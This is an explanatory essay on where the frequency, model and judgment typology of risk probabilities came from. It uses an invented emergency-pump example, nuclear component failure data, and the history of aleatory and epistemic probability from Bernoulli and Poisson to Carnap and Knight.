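# Origins of the frequency, model and judgment typology of risk probabilities

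## What a risk probability can mean and where it can come from

A risk probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely some harm is, such as a house burning down this year or a safety device failing when needed. Insurers use these numbers to price policies, and engineers use them in design. People who work with them often sort them into three kinds. A frequency estimate is based on how often the event occurred in a recorded set of similar cases. A model-based estimate is calculated from a description of how the event would happen, such as a physical law or a diagram of the ways a machine can break. A judgment estimate is a number that a person or panel gives without a calculation that determines it.

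People use this sorting to decide which probabilities to trust. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used a version of it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to reject forecasters' probabilities of human extinction through AI. Whether such an argument works depends partly on what the categories mean. Where did the categories come from, and did philosophers, actuaries and engineers mean the same things by them?

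### Three numbers for one pump

In an invented example, a chemical plant has an emergency cooling pump that stands idle until the main pump stops. The plant manager wants to know the probability that the emergency pump will fail to start. The maintenance log lists 3 failures in 1,000 test starts. Dividing failures by starts gives 0.003.

A designer at the firm that built the pump has no log and works from the parts. To start the pump, a circuit breaker has to close, a relay has to pass on the signal and the motor has to turn. Suppose the breaker fails once in 1,000 attempts and the relay and motor once in 2,000 each. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, all three parts work with probability 0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.9995, or about 0.998, so the pump fails with probability of about 0.002. The designer needs no records of the whole pump starting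 to calculate this, but the list of parts has to be complete. If operators sometimes leave the control switch off after maintenance and the designer did not consider that, 0.002 is too low, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

The manager also asks the plant's engineers for a number. They talk it over, mention the damp in the pump room and settle on 0.01.

The highest of these numbers is five times the lowest. The numbers also mix sources more than their labels suggest. The designer's figure for the breaker most likely came from records of breakers. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled such records for US commercial nuclear plants in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*. They counted 102 failures of circuit breakers to open or close in 119,027 demands (occasions on which a breaker had to act), a little under 1 in 1,000. A model-based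 estimate for a pump can thus rest on frequency estimates for its parts, plus an assumption about how the parts combine. The engineers have presumably seen the log, so their judgment may also rest partly on frequencies.

### Probability, reference classes and Bayes' theorem

Mathematically, a probability is a function that assigns numbers to events under a few rules, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. No event gets a negative number. The event that covers every possibility gets 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So anyone who assigns a probability of 0.003 to the pump failing to start must assign 0.997 to it starting. The rules do not determine the 0.003. Nor do they apply only to probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that suitably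 scaled lengths and masses obey them too.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A in light of B. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tests took place in freezing weather and that 2 of the 3 failures happened then. The probability of freezing weather and failure together is 0.002, and the probability of freezing weather is 0.1, so the probability of failure given freezing weather is 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02. In the other 900 tests, the probability of failure is about 0.001.

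A reference class is the set of cases that someone judges similar enough to the case in question for their frequency to apply to it. A start on a January night belongs with all 1,000 tests and also with the 100 cold ones, and the two classes give probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly seven. The cold tests resemble the case more closely, but their two failures are little evidence. The manager has to choose between the classes, and Kolmogorov's rules don't determine which to use.

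The same choice arises with real pumps. In the records of Ma and colleagues, which mostly cover 2006 to 2020, motor-driven standby pumps failed to start 227 times in 410,593 demands, or 0.55 times per thousand. Steam-turbine-driven standby pumps failed 105 times in 22,512 demands, or 4.7 per thousand. The turbine-driven pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply water when the normal feed stops, failed 52 times in 15,672 demands, or 3.3 per thousand. Pooling the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps gives a rate of 0.77 per thousand. Someone who knew only that a pump was one of these two types would use the pooled rate, which is about four times too low for a turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, even though the data are sound.

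The class can also be defined by the period covered and the type of demand, not just by the kind of pump. The previous edition of the same compilation generally started its records in 1998. Ma and colleagues moved the start to 2006 so that the results would reflect recent performance while still containing enough data. For relief valves, they counted only real demands and left out tests, because real demands better represent how a valve performs in place. By the same reasoning, the invented plant's log, which consists entirely of tests, may not show the manager how the equipment would perform in a real demand. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that accounts of probability that don't rely on frequencies also face versions of this problem.

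Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It follows from the definition of conditional probability in two lines. The probability that a hypothesis A is true and that evidence E turns up can be written either as P(A) × P(E | A) or as P(E) × P(A | E). Set the two equal, divide by P(E), and the result is

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E).

P(A) is the prior probability, the one that holds before the evidence, and P(A | E) is the posterior.

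Suppose the manager hears that the manufacturer shipped some pumps with a bad relay. Pumps with the bad relay fail on 2 starts in 100, sound ones on 1 in 1,000, and the manager thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the plant's pump has the bad relay. The overall probability that it fails at the next start is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029. The pump then fails to start in a test. The probability that it has the bad relay rises from 0.1 to 0.002 / 0.0029, or about 0.69, and if nobody repairs it, the probability that it fails next time is about 0.014. If the pump had instead started 100 times in a row without failing, the probability of a bad relay would have dropped to about 0.016.

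Nobody disputes the theorem's algebra, but people disagree about its usefulness. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a lecture to the Society for Risk Analysis, Kaplan (1997) called the theorem the fundamental law for evaluating evidence, and acknowledged that many statisticians think it true but not much good for anything. Much of that disagreement is about the 0.1, the manager's starting opinion about this particular pump. The failure rates of good and bad relays could come from records, but the starting opinion may have no source except the manager.

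### Meaning, source and warrant

The labels "records", "model" and "judgment" describe a probability's source, which is what someone derived the number from. The manager also needs to ask what the number means and what entitles a person who did not produce it to rely on it, which can be called its warrant. A number from records is not always a fact about the world that anyone may rely on, and a number from judgment is not always a private feeling that nobody else need respect. The three labels tend to give both impressions because they merge the questions of source, meaning and warrant.

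A probability of 0.003 that a pump will fail may be a rate in the world, meaning that about 3 in 1,000 starts fail over a long run, whatever anyone believes. It may also be a degree of belief, the strength of someone's expectation that the pump will fail tonight. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) describes one way to make a degree of belief definite. A person who believes to degree 0.003 that the pump will fail is exactly as uncertain about the failure as about drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 3 balls in 1,000 are red.

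Kaplan makes much the same distinction, using frequency for situations that repeat and confidence for a "one shot" case such as a mission to Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes how confident a particular person is from how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. For example, the engineers might be more worried about the pump than their evidence justifies.

A degree of belief can rest entirely on records. If a new manager who has never seen the pump reads the log of 1,000 tests and expects a failure tonight to degree 0.003, the tests are the only source of that belief. A claim about a rate in the world can also rest on judgment, as when the manager asks the engineers how many of the next 1,000 emergency starts would fail and they answer 10. The designer's 0.002 can likewise be a rate for all pumps of that design or the designer's expectation about one of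 them.

Some probabilities in the nuclear data combine records with belief. Check valves, which let fluid through in one direction only, failed to open 0 times in 44,791 demands, so the observed frequency is zero. Ma and colleagues list an average of about 0.000011, or roughly 1 in 90,000, because they began with a conventional prior distribution, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, that is meant to contain very little information. In effect, it adds half a failure to the count and one demand to the total. The extra half failure is the entire numerator for the check valves, but it hardly matters for engine-driven standby pumps, which had 13 failures in 17,773 demands. Certain safety valves on reactor coolant systems failed to close in 2 of 4 demands, but their listed average is 0.041 rather than 0.5 because four demands were too few to outweigh the prior used in that calculation.

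Some engineers would say that probability has only one meaning. Flage and colleagues quote George Apostolakis, who wrote in 1990 that "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief" and that further distinctions are a convenience for studying complex phenomena. If Apostolakis is right, the log's 0.003, the designer's 0.002 and the engineers' 0.01 are equally subjective, so any reason to trust the engineers' number less has to come from the evidence behind it.

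The question of warrant arises because the person who estimates a risk is usually not the person who decides what to do about it. Flage and colleagues accept that a degree of belief may be enough for the decision when one person does both jobs. They worry about the more common case, in which analysts supply probabilities to, say, politicians who must choose protective measures for a whole society. The same probability can come from good models, plentiful data and experts who agree, or from poor models, hardly any data and strong assumptions. Flage and colleagues recommend giving decision makers the background knowledge along with the probability.

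Suppose the engineers had also settled on 0.003, after a minute's thought. Both their number and the log's could express a degree of belief about tonight's start, but the manager would have better grounds for relying on the log. If, however, the 1,000 tests dated from before a refit that replaced the motor, and the engineers had a long history of estimates that somebody had checked against what happened, their judgment could well be the better guide. A short record can also be weaker than a model. A pump that fails 2 times in 100 will get through twenty starts without a failure about two times in three, so a calculation from well-tested parts may be a better guide than a record of twenty clean starts.

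Kaplan hoped to close the gap between what a person believes and what the evidence warrants. He held that a probability is the degree of confidence that the evidence determines through Bayes' theorem, regardless of who assesses it. He cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the principle that two beings with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. A stranger could then rely on someone else's degree of belief after checking the evidence and the calculation. This nearly works with plenty of data, because different starting points then give similar results. For 3 failures in 1,000 tests, the Jeffreys starting point gives about 0.0035. Another common starting point, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, gives about 0.0040. Few plant managers would act differently on the two figures.

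With no failures on record, the same two starting points give estimates that differ by a factor of two, however many demands there have been. This doesn't refute Jaynes's principle, since a full statement of the background knowledge might single out one starting point, but in practice somebody has to choose. Ma and colleagues report that an earlier update of their compilation replaced one starting distribution with the Jeffreys one because the old one had led to excessive uncertainty in the final estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it is based on how the estimates would behave in use rather than on the failure records.

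## Aleatory and epistemic probability since the seventeenth century

Philosophers and mathematicians had noticed that "probability" has two senses long before engineers disagreed about whether a failure probability is a rate or a degree of belief. The two senses are usually called aleatory, from the Latin for a game of dice, and epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. An aleatory probability is the tendency of some arrangement in the world, such as a coin and a way of tossing it, to produce a given result, as seen in how often that result occurs over many repetitions. An epistemic probability is a degree of belief, or the degree to which the evidence supports a claim.

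For a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, the aleatory and epistemic probabilities of heads are both 1/2. Once someone has tossed the coin and covered it with a hand, it already shows heads or tails, so the aleatory probability of heads is 1 or 0, if it makes sense to speak of one at all. Anyone who hasn't looked can still reasonably give heads an epistemic probability of 1/2, while anyone who peeked will give it 1 or 0. The chance of heads in tosses of this kind is still 1/2, but the onlookers are judging a particular toss that has already happened.

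### Hacking's thesis and the natural sign

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a historical explanation of why "probability" has both an aleatory and an epistemic sense. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975, new edition 2006), he argued that the modern concept emerged around 1660 and had both senses from the start. People had thrown dice for millennia, and the word "probable" was old, but in the Renaissance it described an opinion approved by some authority or respected judge. In Hacking's view, people still lacked the concept of evidence by which one thing indicates, without proving, the state of another.

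Hacking claimed that people had no concept for such inferences, not that they had never drawn them. The historian Lorraine Daston, reviewing the new edition in *The History of Emergences* (2007), gives the example of sailors, who have presumably always taken a red morning sky as a warning.

Hacking thought the concept came from medicine, alchemy and other "low sciences". Astronomy and mechanics aimed at proof, but a physician could offer only opinion, based on reading signs. Renaissance writers held that God had put signs into things. A symptom was therefore a kind of testimony from God, the best possible witness, and it could make an opinion probable in the old sense of approved. But some signs were more reliable than others, and a physician could also ask how often a given symptom had been followed by death. On Hacking's account, the sign turned into evidence at the end of the Renaissance.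 It still made a belief worthy of approval, which is the epistemic sense of probability, but now because predictions based on it usually came true, which is a matter of frequency.

Several texts from the 1660s fit these dates. The Port-Royal *Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, contains what Hacking considers the first measurement of something called probability. In its example, ten people each put a crown into a pot that one of them will win, so each has nine degrees of probability of losing a crown and one of winning nine. In the same year, John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from London's lists of deaths. In 1665 the young Leibniz, who knew nothing of the work in Paris on games of chance, proposed measuring degrees of legal proof on a scale from 0 to 1.

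### What the critics found before 1660

Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell replied in *On the emergence of probability* (1979) that ancient works on rhetoric and divination already contained the concept of evidence that Hacking had dated to the seventeenth century. According to Daston, Hacking acknowledged the force of this argument in his 2006 introduction. It is a serious objection to the story about signs, because a concept that ancient orators already had can't explain the change in 1660.

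Medieval courts on the Continent graded evidence and could count a single good eyewitness as half a proof. Catholic theologians argued over how probable an opinion had to be before a person could act on it in good conscience. Italian merchants were selling marine insurance in the fourteenth century, at prices that depended on the voyage. The courts were grading support for a conclusion and the merchants were pricing a danger, though neither had a calculus of probability. Norbert Meusnier's *L'émergence d'une mathématique du probable au XVIIe siècle* (1996) compares the seventeenth-century mathematics of probability with surviving traces of quantified probability from the fourteenth century.

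Gamblers also had a mathematical theory of games, which John Norton (2022) reconstructs in *Chance Combinatorics* as complete for its purpose and containing only one of Hacking's two senses of probability. It started with a device, such as a well-made die, built so that each face had an equal chance. Players then counted the equal cases behind each result. With three dice, for example, the totals 9 and 10 can each be made from six combinations of numbers, but Galileo worked out that 25 of the 216 possible throws give 9 and 27 give 10. A thirteenth-century Latin poem, *De Vetula*, had already tabulated such counts. The theory also held that fair stakes are proportional to chances, so a fair bet on 10 against 9 is 27 to 25 if other throws don't count.

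Nobody used this theory to measure belief, and it did not connect chances exactly to frequencies, since experienced players knew that the two matched only roughly. Christiaan Huygens justified the rule for fair bets in 1657 without using frequencies. Suppose three players each have equal chances of receiving a, b or c, and the prizes rotate among them so that each outcome gives one player a, another b and the third c. No one has an advantage, and each must pay in (a + b + c)/3 to cover the prizes, so each player's position is worth that amount.

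The theory also had no common scale for different games. In 1693 Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton whether it was easier to throw at least one six with six dice or at least two sixes with twelve. Newton counted 31,031 winning throws out of 46,656 in the first game and 1,346,704,211 out of 2,176,782,336 in the second. A modern reader would compare the ratios, 0.665 and 0.619. Newton instead worked out what each player should put into a total stake of £1,000, about £665 in the first game and £619 in the second, and compared the stakes. Norton thinks this extra step makes sense only if the ratio of winning cases to all cases was not yet a basic quantity.

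Hacking's date has held up better than his explanation. Before 1660, orators already had evidence, lawyers had degrees of proof and gamblers had counts of chances. People seem to have first used the same sort of number for all of these, and called it probability, in the decades that followed. The change was also gradual. Jacques Ozanam's popular handbook of 1694 still treated games of chance without the word "probability", and an exact link between chances and frequencies came only with the theorem that Jakob Bernoulli published in 1713. Daston observes that even Hacking's critics continued to ask, as he had, how the concept emerged.

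### Equally possible cases and reasonable people

For more than a century after Bernoulli, mathematicians mostly saw no need to separate the two senses. Hacking attributes this partly to the phrase "equally possible". In 1678 Leibniz defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. If possibility is a property of things, the six faces of a die are equally possible because its shape favours none of them. If it is a property of propositions, the faces are equally possible because we have no more reason to expect one than another. The probability of a four is 1/6 on both readings, so writers could use the definition without choosing between them.

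Another reason is the purpose of the mathematics. Daston argued in *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* (1988) that French and English writers between about 1650 and 1840 were trying to reduce "good sense to a calculus", that is, to describe mathematically how a reasonable person judges under uncertainty. It was natural to suppose that such a person's confidence in a result would follow its chances, so one calculation served for both.

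That works for dice that everyone knows to be fair. It stops working when the reasonable person does not know the chances.

### Poisson and Cournot separate the words

In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson gave the two senses different names, "probability" and "chance". He defined the probability of an event as our reason to believe that it will happen or has happened. This definition applies equally to a ball still to be drawn from an urn and to one that someone has drawn but not yet looked at. Chance belongs to the event itself, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

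His example is an untested coin. No real coin is perfectly symmetrical, so the chances of heads and tails cannot be exactly equal. But a person who has never tossed this coin has no reason to expect either side, so for them the probability of heads is 1/2. The results of many tosses change that probability but not the chance. This example separates the two more clearly than the covered coin does, because here the chance and the probability differ even before the toss.

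Poisson also concluded that if A knows everything that B knows and something more, we should adopt A's judgement, even when A has less reason to be confident in it than B has in the contrary one. B's probability can be close to 1 because B doesn't know the facts that count against it.

The economist and mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot made the same distinction in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843), calling the two senses objective and subjective. He had described his plans to Poisson by letter, and he printed the reply of January 1836, in which Poisson said he made the same distinction between the words and strongly insisted on it. The two men therefore knew they agreed before either book appeared.

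Cournot also argued that chance can be objective even if every event has a cause. He defined a chance event as one where independent chains of causes meet. If two brothers serve in the same corps and die in the same battle, their deaths may well be connected, since one may have followed the other into the army. If one dies on the northern frontier and the other at the foot of the Alps on the same day, each death has its causes but nothing links them, so the coincidence is due to chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace had held that probability is relative partly to our knowledge and partly to our ignorance, which suggests that a mind that knew all causes would have no use for it. Cournot replied that the faces of an irregular die would still come up in some ratio, which such a mind would know far better than we do.

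Cournot gave subjective probability a much smaller role. In his example, two gamblers bet on a pair of dice, one on a double six and the other on a two and a one. The first result can occur in one way and the second in two, so if neither player knows anything about the dice, stakes of 1 to 2 are fair, even if the dice are loaded. An umpire who knew about the loading and approved those stakes would be cheating one of the players. Cournot thought subjective probability had almost no legitimate uses beyond this sort of bet, and that applying it to natural phenomena or social facts leads to mistakes.

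Cournot did not keep strictly to his own vocabulary. He kept using "probability" for objective possibility because everyone else did. Oscar Sheynin, who translated both books, doubts that Poisson was wholly consistent either.

### Cournot's probability without a number

Cournot also recognised a third kind, which he called philosophical probability. Suppose that four measurements of some quantity, each between 1 and 10,000, form a geometric progression, so that each is the same multiple of the one before. Most people would suspect a law. Cournot thought that the probability of a law could not be calculated here. The calculation would have to compare the number of simple laws that the measurements might have followed with the number of all possible laws, but both numbers are unlimited and there is no single correct way to rank laws by simplicity. The judgement that there is a law can range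 from a faint suspicion to a conviction that excludes doubt, and it differs from one person to another.

Cournot took his real example from astronomy. From Venus outwards, the gaps between the orbits of the planets then known roughly doubled, following the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, if the small bodies between Mars and Jupiter were counted as one planet. Mercury did not fit. He found it very hard to attribute the pattern to chance, and he thought any attempt to express that probability as a number was an illusion. Three years after his book, astronomers found Neptune, much closer to Uranus than another doubling would put it.

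Sheynin compares these philosophical probabilities to expert opinions. Like judgment estimates, they come from someone weighing considerations that no formula combines. But judgment estimates are numerical, and Cournot objected to putting a number on philosophical probabilities.

### Carnap's two concepts and the three kinds of estimate

In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *The Two Concepts of Probability*, proposed using subscripts to keep two meanings of "probability" from being confused. Probability₁ is the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. Probability₂ is the relative frequency of some feature in the long run. Suppose a bent coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. How strongly this record supports heads on the next toss is a question about probability₁, and Carnap held that the answer is a matter of logic, which later tosses cannot refute. The claim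 that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time in the long run is about probability₂, and later tosses could give us reason to abandon it.

Probability₁ is epistemic, but "subjective" is a poor description of it because it depends on the evidence and not on who assesses it. The probabilities that Kaplan wanted in risk analysis share this property.

The subscripts were not widely adopted. Daston lists four possible meanings of a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow: that forecasters are 70 per cent certain of rain, that it rained on 70 per cent of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 70 per cent of the period, or that 70 per cent of well-informed forecasters expect rain. The second is closest to the official meaning, but the others have had supporters too, some of them meteorologists.

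The aleatory and epistemic senses concern what a probability means, while the three kinds of estimate mostly concern where the number came from. Frequency estimates are therefore not always aleatory, nor judgment estimates always epistemic, and model-based estimates need not fall somewhere between. The bent coin shows this, as the pump did. Suppose someone puts the probability of heads at 0.6, whether from the record, from the coin's shape or by guessing, and applies it to a toss that has landed but is still covered by a hand. If the hand lifts to show heads, the probability they give to heads on that toss rises to 1, whichever method they used, while their estimate of the coin's long-run tendency barely changes.

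Poisson's calculations about juries also fall into more than one category. He estimated that, under the French rules of 1825 to 1830, a defendant convicted of a crime against the person by at least eight votes to four was guilty with a probability of a little over 0.98, where "guilty" meant that the case met the standard for conviction. He derived this figure from counts of convictions in court records, covering thousands of verdicts, using a model in which jurors vote correctly with a certain probability. The figure is epistemic when applied to one convict, whose guilt or innocence is already settled, as 1/2 is for the covered coin, but it can be read as a rate across all such convictions. Sheynin notes that Poisson never mentioned that jurors might influence one another. If they do, the figure may be badly wrong on both readings.

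## A priori, statistical and estimated probabilities from Bernoulli to Knight

Poisson, Cournot and Carnap separated the meanings of the word "probability", but other writers sorted probabilities by how people find them. In the 1680s the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli distinguished two ways of finding a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight listed three. His list looks much like the sorting into models, records and judgment, though the likeness is weakest for models.

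### Bernoulli's two ways of finding the cases

Bernoulli came to the distinction through a marriage contract. *The difficult birth of stochastics* (Mattmüller, 2014) describes his diary entry from the winter of 1685–86 about how to split the inheritances that a couple expect from their parents if one of the couple dies. Bernoulli first assumed that every order of deaths was equally likely. But a bride will probably outlive her father and father-in-law, so he tried counting the diseases that could kill each person. He soon gave that up too, because any such count was more or less arbitrary. He wrote that in these matters it is safest to estimate a probability a posteriori, from the outcomes of many similar cases, rather than a priori, from the cause.

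Bernoulli set out his two methods in Part IV of the *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecturing*), published in 1713, eight years after his death. Oscar Sheynin translated it into English as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005). Bernoulli defines probability as a degree of certainty, which is related to complete certainty as a part is to the whole. He holds that every event is certain in itself. A die that leaves the hand in a given position and at a given speed can land in only one way. We call its fall a matter of chance, and an eclipse necessary, only because astronomers have learned to calculate eclipses. Both of Bernoulli's methods therefore give an epistemic probability, but they obtain the number from different sources.

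One finds a probability by comparing the cases in which something would happen with the cases in which it would not. This is easy for a die, because each face is one case and none turns up more easily than another. But nobody can count the diseases that attack the body at each age, or say how much more easily plague kills than rabies does. Bernoulli proposed to learn the ratio from what had happened to other people. If 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man named Titius died within ten years, then there are twice as many cases in which Titius dies within the next ten years as cases in which he survives them.

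Bernoulli gave another example in a letter of October 1703, which survives in Leibniz and Bernoulli's *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. We know how much more probable it is to throw seven than eight with two dice (six ways against five), but not how much more probable it is that a man of twenty will outlive a man of sixty than the reverse. If the young man had outlived the old one in 1,000 observed pairs and died first in 500, Bernoulli would conclude that the young man was twice as likely to outlive the old one as to die first. He invented these figures. In the correspondence he repeatedly asked Leibniz for a treatise on annuities by the Dutch statesman Jan de Witt, but Leibniz could not find his copy.

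Bernoulli knew that such a ratio holds for young and old men in general, but he wrote that an old man may reasonably hope to outlive a young man who is sickly and lives intemperately. He had no separate category for judgment, although some of his numbers seem to rest on it alone. When he discussed whether a notary had falsified the date on a document, he put the probability that it was genuine at 49/50, because hardly one notary in fifty would dare commit such a fraud. He cited no count of notaries. He added that the figure no longer applies once we have reason to think that this notary is the one in fifty who would.

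### The theorem and what it assumes

Bernoulli remarked that even the most stupid person knows by instinct that many observations are a better guide than few. He wanted to know whether enough observations could bring someone as close as they liked to certainty about the true ratio, or whether no number of observations could take them past some limit, such as 3/4 of certainty.

Suppose that r cases produce an event and s cases do not. Write t for r + s, so that the probability of the event in each trial is p = r/t, and let X be the number of times it occurs in N trials. Bernoulli proved that for any number c, however large, some number of trials makes it more than c times as probable that X/N lies within 1/t of p as that it lies further away:

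P(|X/N − p| ≤ 1/t) > c/(c + 1).

Multiplying r and s by the same number leaves p unchanged and makes the margin 1/t as narrow as anyone wants. In modern terms, for every positive number ε,

P(|X/N − p| < ε) → 1 as N → ∞.

So there is no ceiling. This is the first version of what mathematicians now call the law of large numbers.

Bernoulli's example was an urn holding 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, from which someone repeatedly draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. The probability of drawing white is 0.6. He calculated that 25,550 draws are enough to make it more than a thousand times as probable that the observed share of white lies between 0.58 and 0.62 as that it lies outside those limits. For odds of ten thousand to one, he needed 31,258 draws. His method gives more draws than necessary, and a modern approximation gives about 6,500 for the thousand-to-one case.

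The theorem assumes that the probability is the same in every trial and that no trial affects another, which is why each pebble has to be put back after it is drawn. It also describes how samples will behave when p is known, whereas someone studying deaths has the sample and wants to find p. In the preface to Sung's *Translations from James Bernoulli* (1966), the statistician A. P. Dempster observes that Bernoulli clearly meant the theorem to apply when p is unknown and seems to have thought this use self-evident. It is not self-evident, because inferring p from the draws also requires a starting opinion about p, as Bayes' theorem shows.

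### Leibniz's new diseases

Leibniz replied to Bernoulli in December 1703 that a finite number of experiments cannot settle something that depends on an infinite number of cases. He argued that nature's patterns hold only in general. New diseases keep appearing, so however many deaths people record, future deaths may not follow the same rule. He compared the problem to finding the path of a comet, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of observed positions. He granted that an estimate from experience would still be useful and good enough in practice.

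Bernoulli answered the following April. He said infinity was no obstacle, because two infinite quantities can have a finite ratio. If diseases multiply, he said, people must make new observations, and anyone who used current records from London or Paris to estimate how long our remote ancestors lived would be badly wrong. He conceded more about the comet. A fifth position on the same parabola rules out infinitely many curves that fitted the first four, but he admitted that the inference would be flimsy without assuming that nature follows simple paths.

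Bernoulli's reply to Leibniz about diseases also concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because new observations reveal a new death rate only after people have begun to die at that rate. If someone secretly changed the urn from 60 per cent white to 40 per cent white halfway through the 25,550 draws, the observed share would be very close to 50 per cent, which was never the share in the urn. The theorem establishes how many draws are enough if the contents stay the same, but gives no reason to think that they will. Anyone who forecasts from a mortality table needs some other reason to expect death rates to stay the same. Dempster, who thinks Leibniz's argument is still worth pondering, takes it as an objection to any inference from a finite sample to an infinite population.

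### Knight's three types

Knight (1921) wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why profit exists. Under perfect competition, the price of a product should fall to its cost. A firm that knows the probability of a loss can treat it as a cost, so the danger of loss does not by itself explain why some firms earn more. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to the price. A firm too small for its losses to even out can pool them with other firms' losses through insurance. Knight thought profit must come from something firms cannot deal with in this way, and he divided probabilities into three types to isolate it.

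An a priori probability is calculated from general principles. Knight wrote that if we know a die is perfect, it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find the probability of a six. He considered the throws a completely homogeneous class, meaning that they are identical except for really indeterminate factors.

A statistical probability comes from tabulating what has happened. Calculating from principles the chance that a building will burn down would be as ridiculous as using statistics for the die. No two buildings are as alike as two throws, so insurers keep dividing their classes more finely and also use judgment to adjust the rate for a particular building. Like Leibniz, Knight thought that records were not enough. He said that any great confidence that past proportions will continue also depends on a judgment that the remaining causes are indeterminate.

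Estimates are used when there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory works through whatever can be measured, but the result is still a judgment, because too few other decisions are similar enough for anyone to tally their outcomes.

Knight insisted that a manufacturer considering an expansion makes two estimates, one of how it will turn out and another of how far to trust that forecast. The economist Irving Fisher had recognised only one, the feeling of probability. Knight thought that people act as much on their confidence in a forecast as on how favourable it is, so they often have to choose between a smaller gain they expect with more confidence and a larger one they expect with less.

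Knight said that when the forecast is itself a probability, the degree of uncertainty a person feels is the product of two ratios, but this is too simple. Suppose the manufacturer puts the expansion's chance of success at 0.8 and thinks there is an even chance that this figure is sound. The product is 0.4, but that is the overall chance of success only if the expansion is certain to fail when the figure is unsound. If the chance of success is 0.6 when the figure is unsound, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

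Even if no other expansion is like this one, records of the manufacturer's other decisions can help with the second estimate. People form opinions from experience of how often they and others judge correctly, and Knight thought that businesses rely heavily on these opinions when choosing and paying managers.

In his next chapter, Knight reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainties, which include both a priori and statistical probabilities, and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind that calls for estimates. He also suggested calling them "objective" and "subjective" probability. The distinction matters to a business because grouping many cases turns a risk into a predictable cost. He thought the distinction made no practical difference to someone who treats a single decision as an isolated case.

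### Differences of degree and of kind

Knight's account of how the three types relate is hard to make consistent. He called a priori and statistical probabilities "logically different", but said that estimates differ from statistical probabilities in "degree only", with cases at every point between a group of nearly identical hazards and a unique act of judgment. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, reads him as placing all three types on one scale of homogeneity, running from a priori probabilities through statistical probabilities to estimates.

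In *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Runde (1998) found an "elementary confusion" in Knight's scheme. Runde's counterexample, as reported by Gerrard, is a weighted die. Its throws are as alike as those of a fair die, but its faces are not equally probable, so one has to throw it many times to learn the probabilities. A priori calculation therefore requires equally probable outcomes as well as homogeneous cases. According to a summary on an economics blog, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Frank Knight's Thought* (2014), Runde rejected the single scale altogether, because knowledge available before any trial differs in kind from knowledge gained through trials.

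Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) also argue for three distinct categories in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, which draws on Knight's unpublished papers. They trace Knight's method to James Creighton, who taught him logic at Cornell and wrote in his textbook that the classes in a division must not overlap. In the same textbook, Creighton had already contrasted calculating chances mathematically with relying on past frequencies when we cannot list all the possibilities. They also quote Knight, who in 1942 still insisted on a "categorical difference" between games of chance and life insurance.

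That evidence supports a sharp distinction between a priori and statistical probabilities, and the weighted die shows why it is needed. The evidence gives much weaker support for separating statistical probabilities from estimates, because similarity comes in degrees and a loose enough standard will always produce a class of similar cases. For instance, someone could count how many past factory expansions had succeeded. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result, but he would not quite call the exercise meaningless.

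### Whether an estimate is a probability

Knight called estimates, which people make under uncertainty, a third type of probability judgment, and said it could hardly be overemphasised that people do judge probabilities in such cases. He denied that these judgments measure an objective probability. The manufacturer can say 0.8, but no calculation or table of similar cases shows that 0.8 is right. Economists have nevertheless usually taken Knight to mean that we can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. Langlois and Cosgel (1993) reject this reading in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* and say it was still dominant when they wrote. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) cautions against citing Knight as an authority for the view that nobody can use probabilities where uncertainty is "unmeasurable".

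Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell proposed in 1987 that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was about insurance. On their reading, as Langlois and Cosgel report it, Knight accepted that people can form subjective probabilities about anything, and by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets would collapse, perhaps because insured people take less care or because the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. This is right about subjective probabilities, and insurance is central to Knight's argument. But he knew that people sometimes buy insurance against unique events. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* cites his remarks on Lloyd's of London, where a business could insure against a royal coronation not taking place on schedule. Knight regarded the pricing of such policies as almost pure guesswork, so an event can be insurable without being a measured risk.

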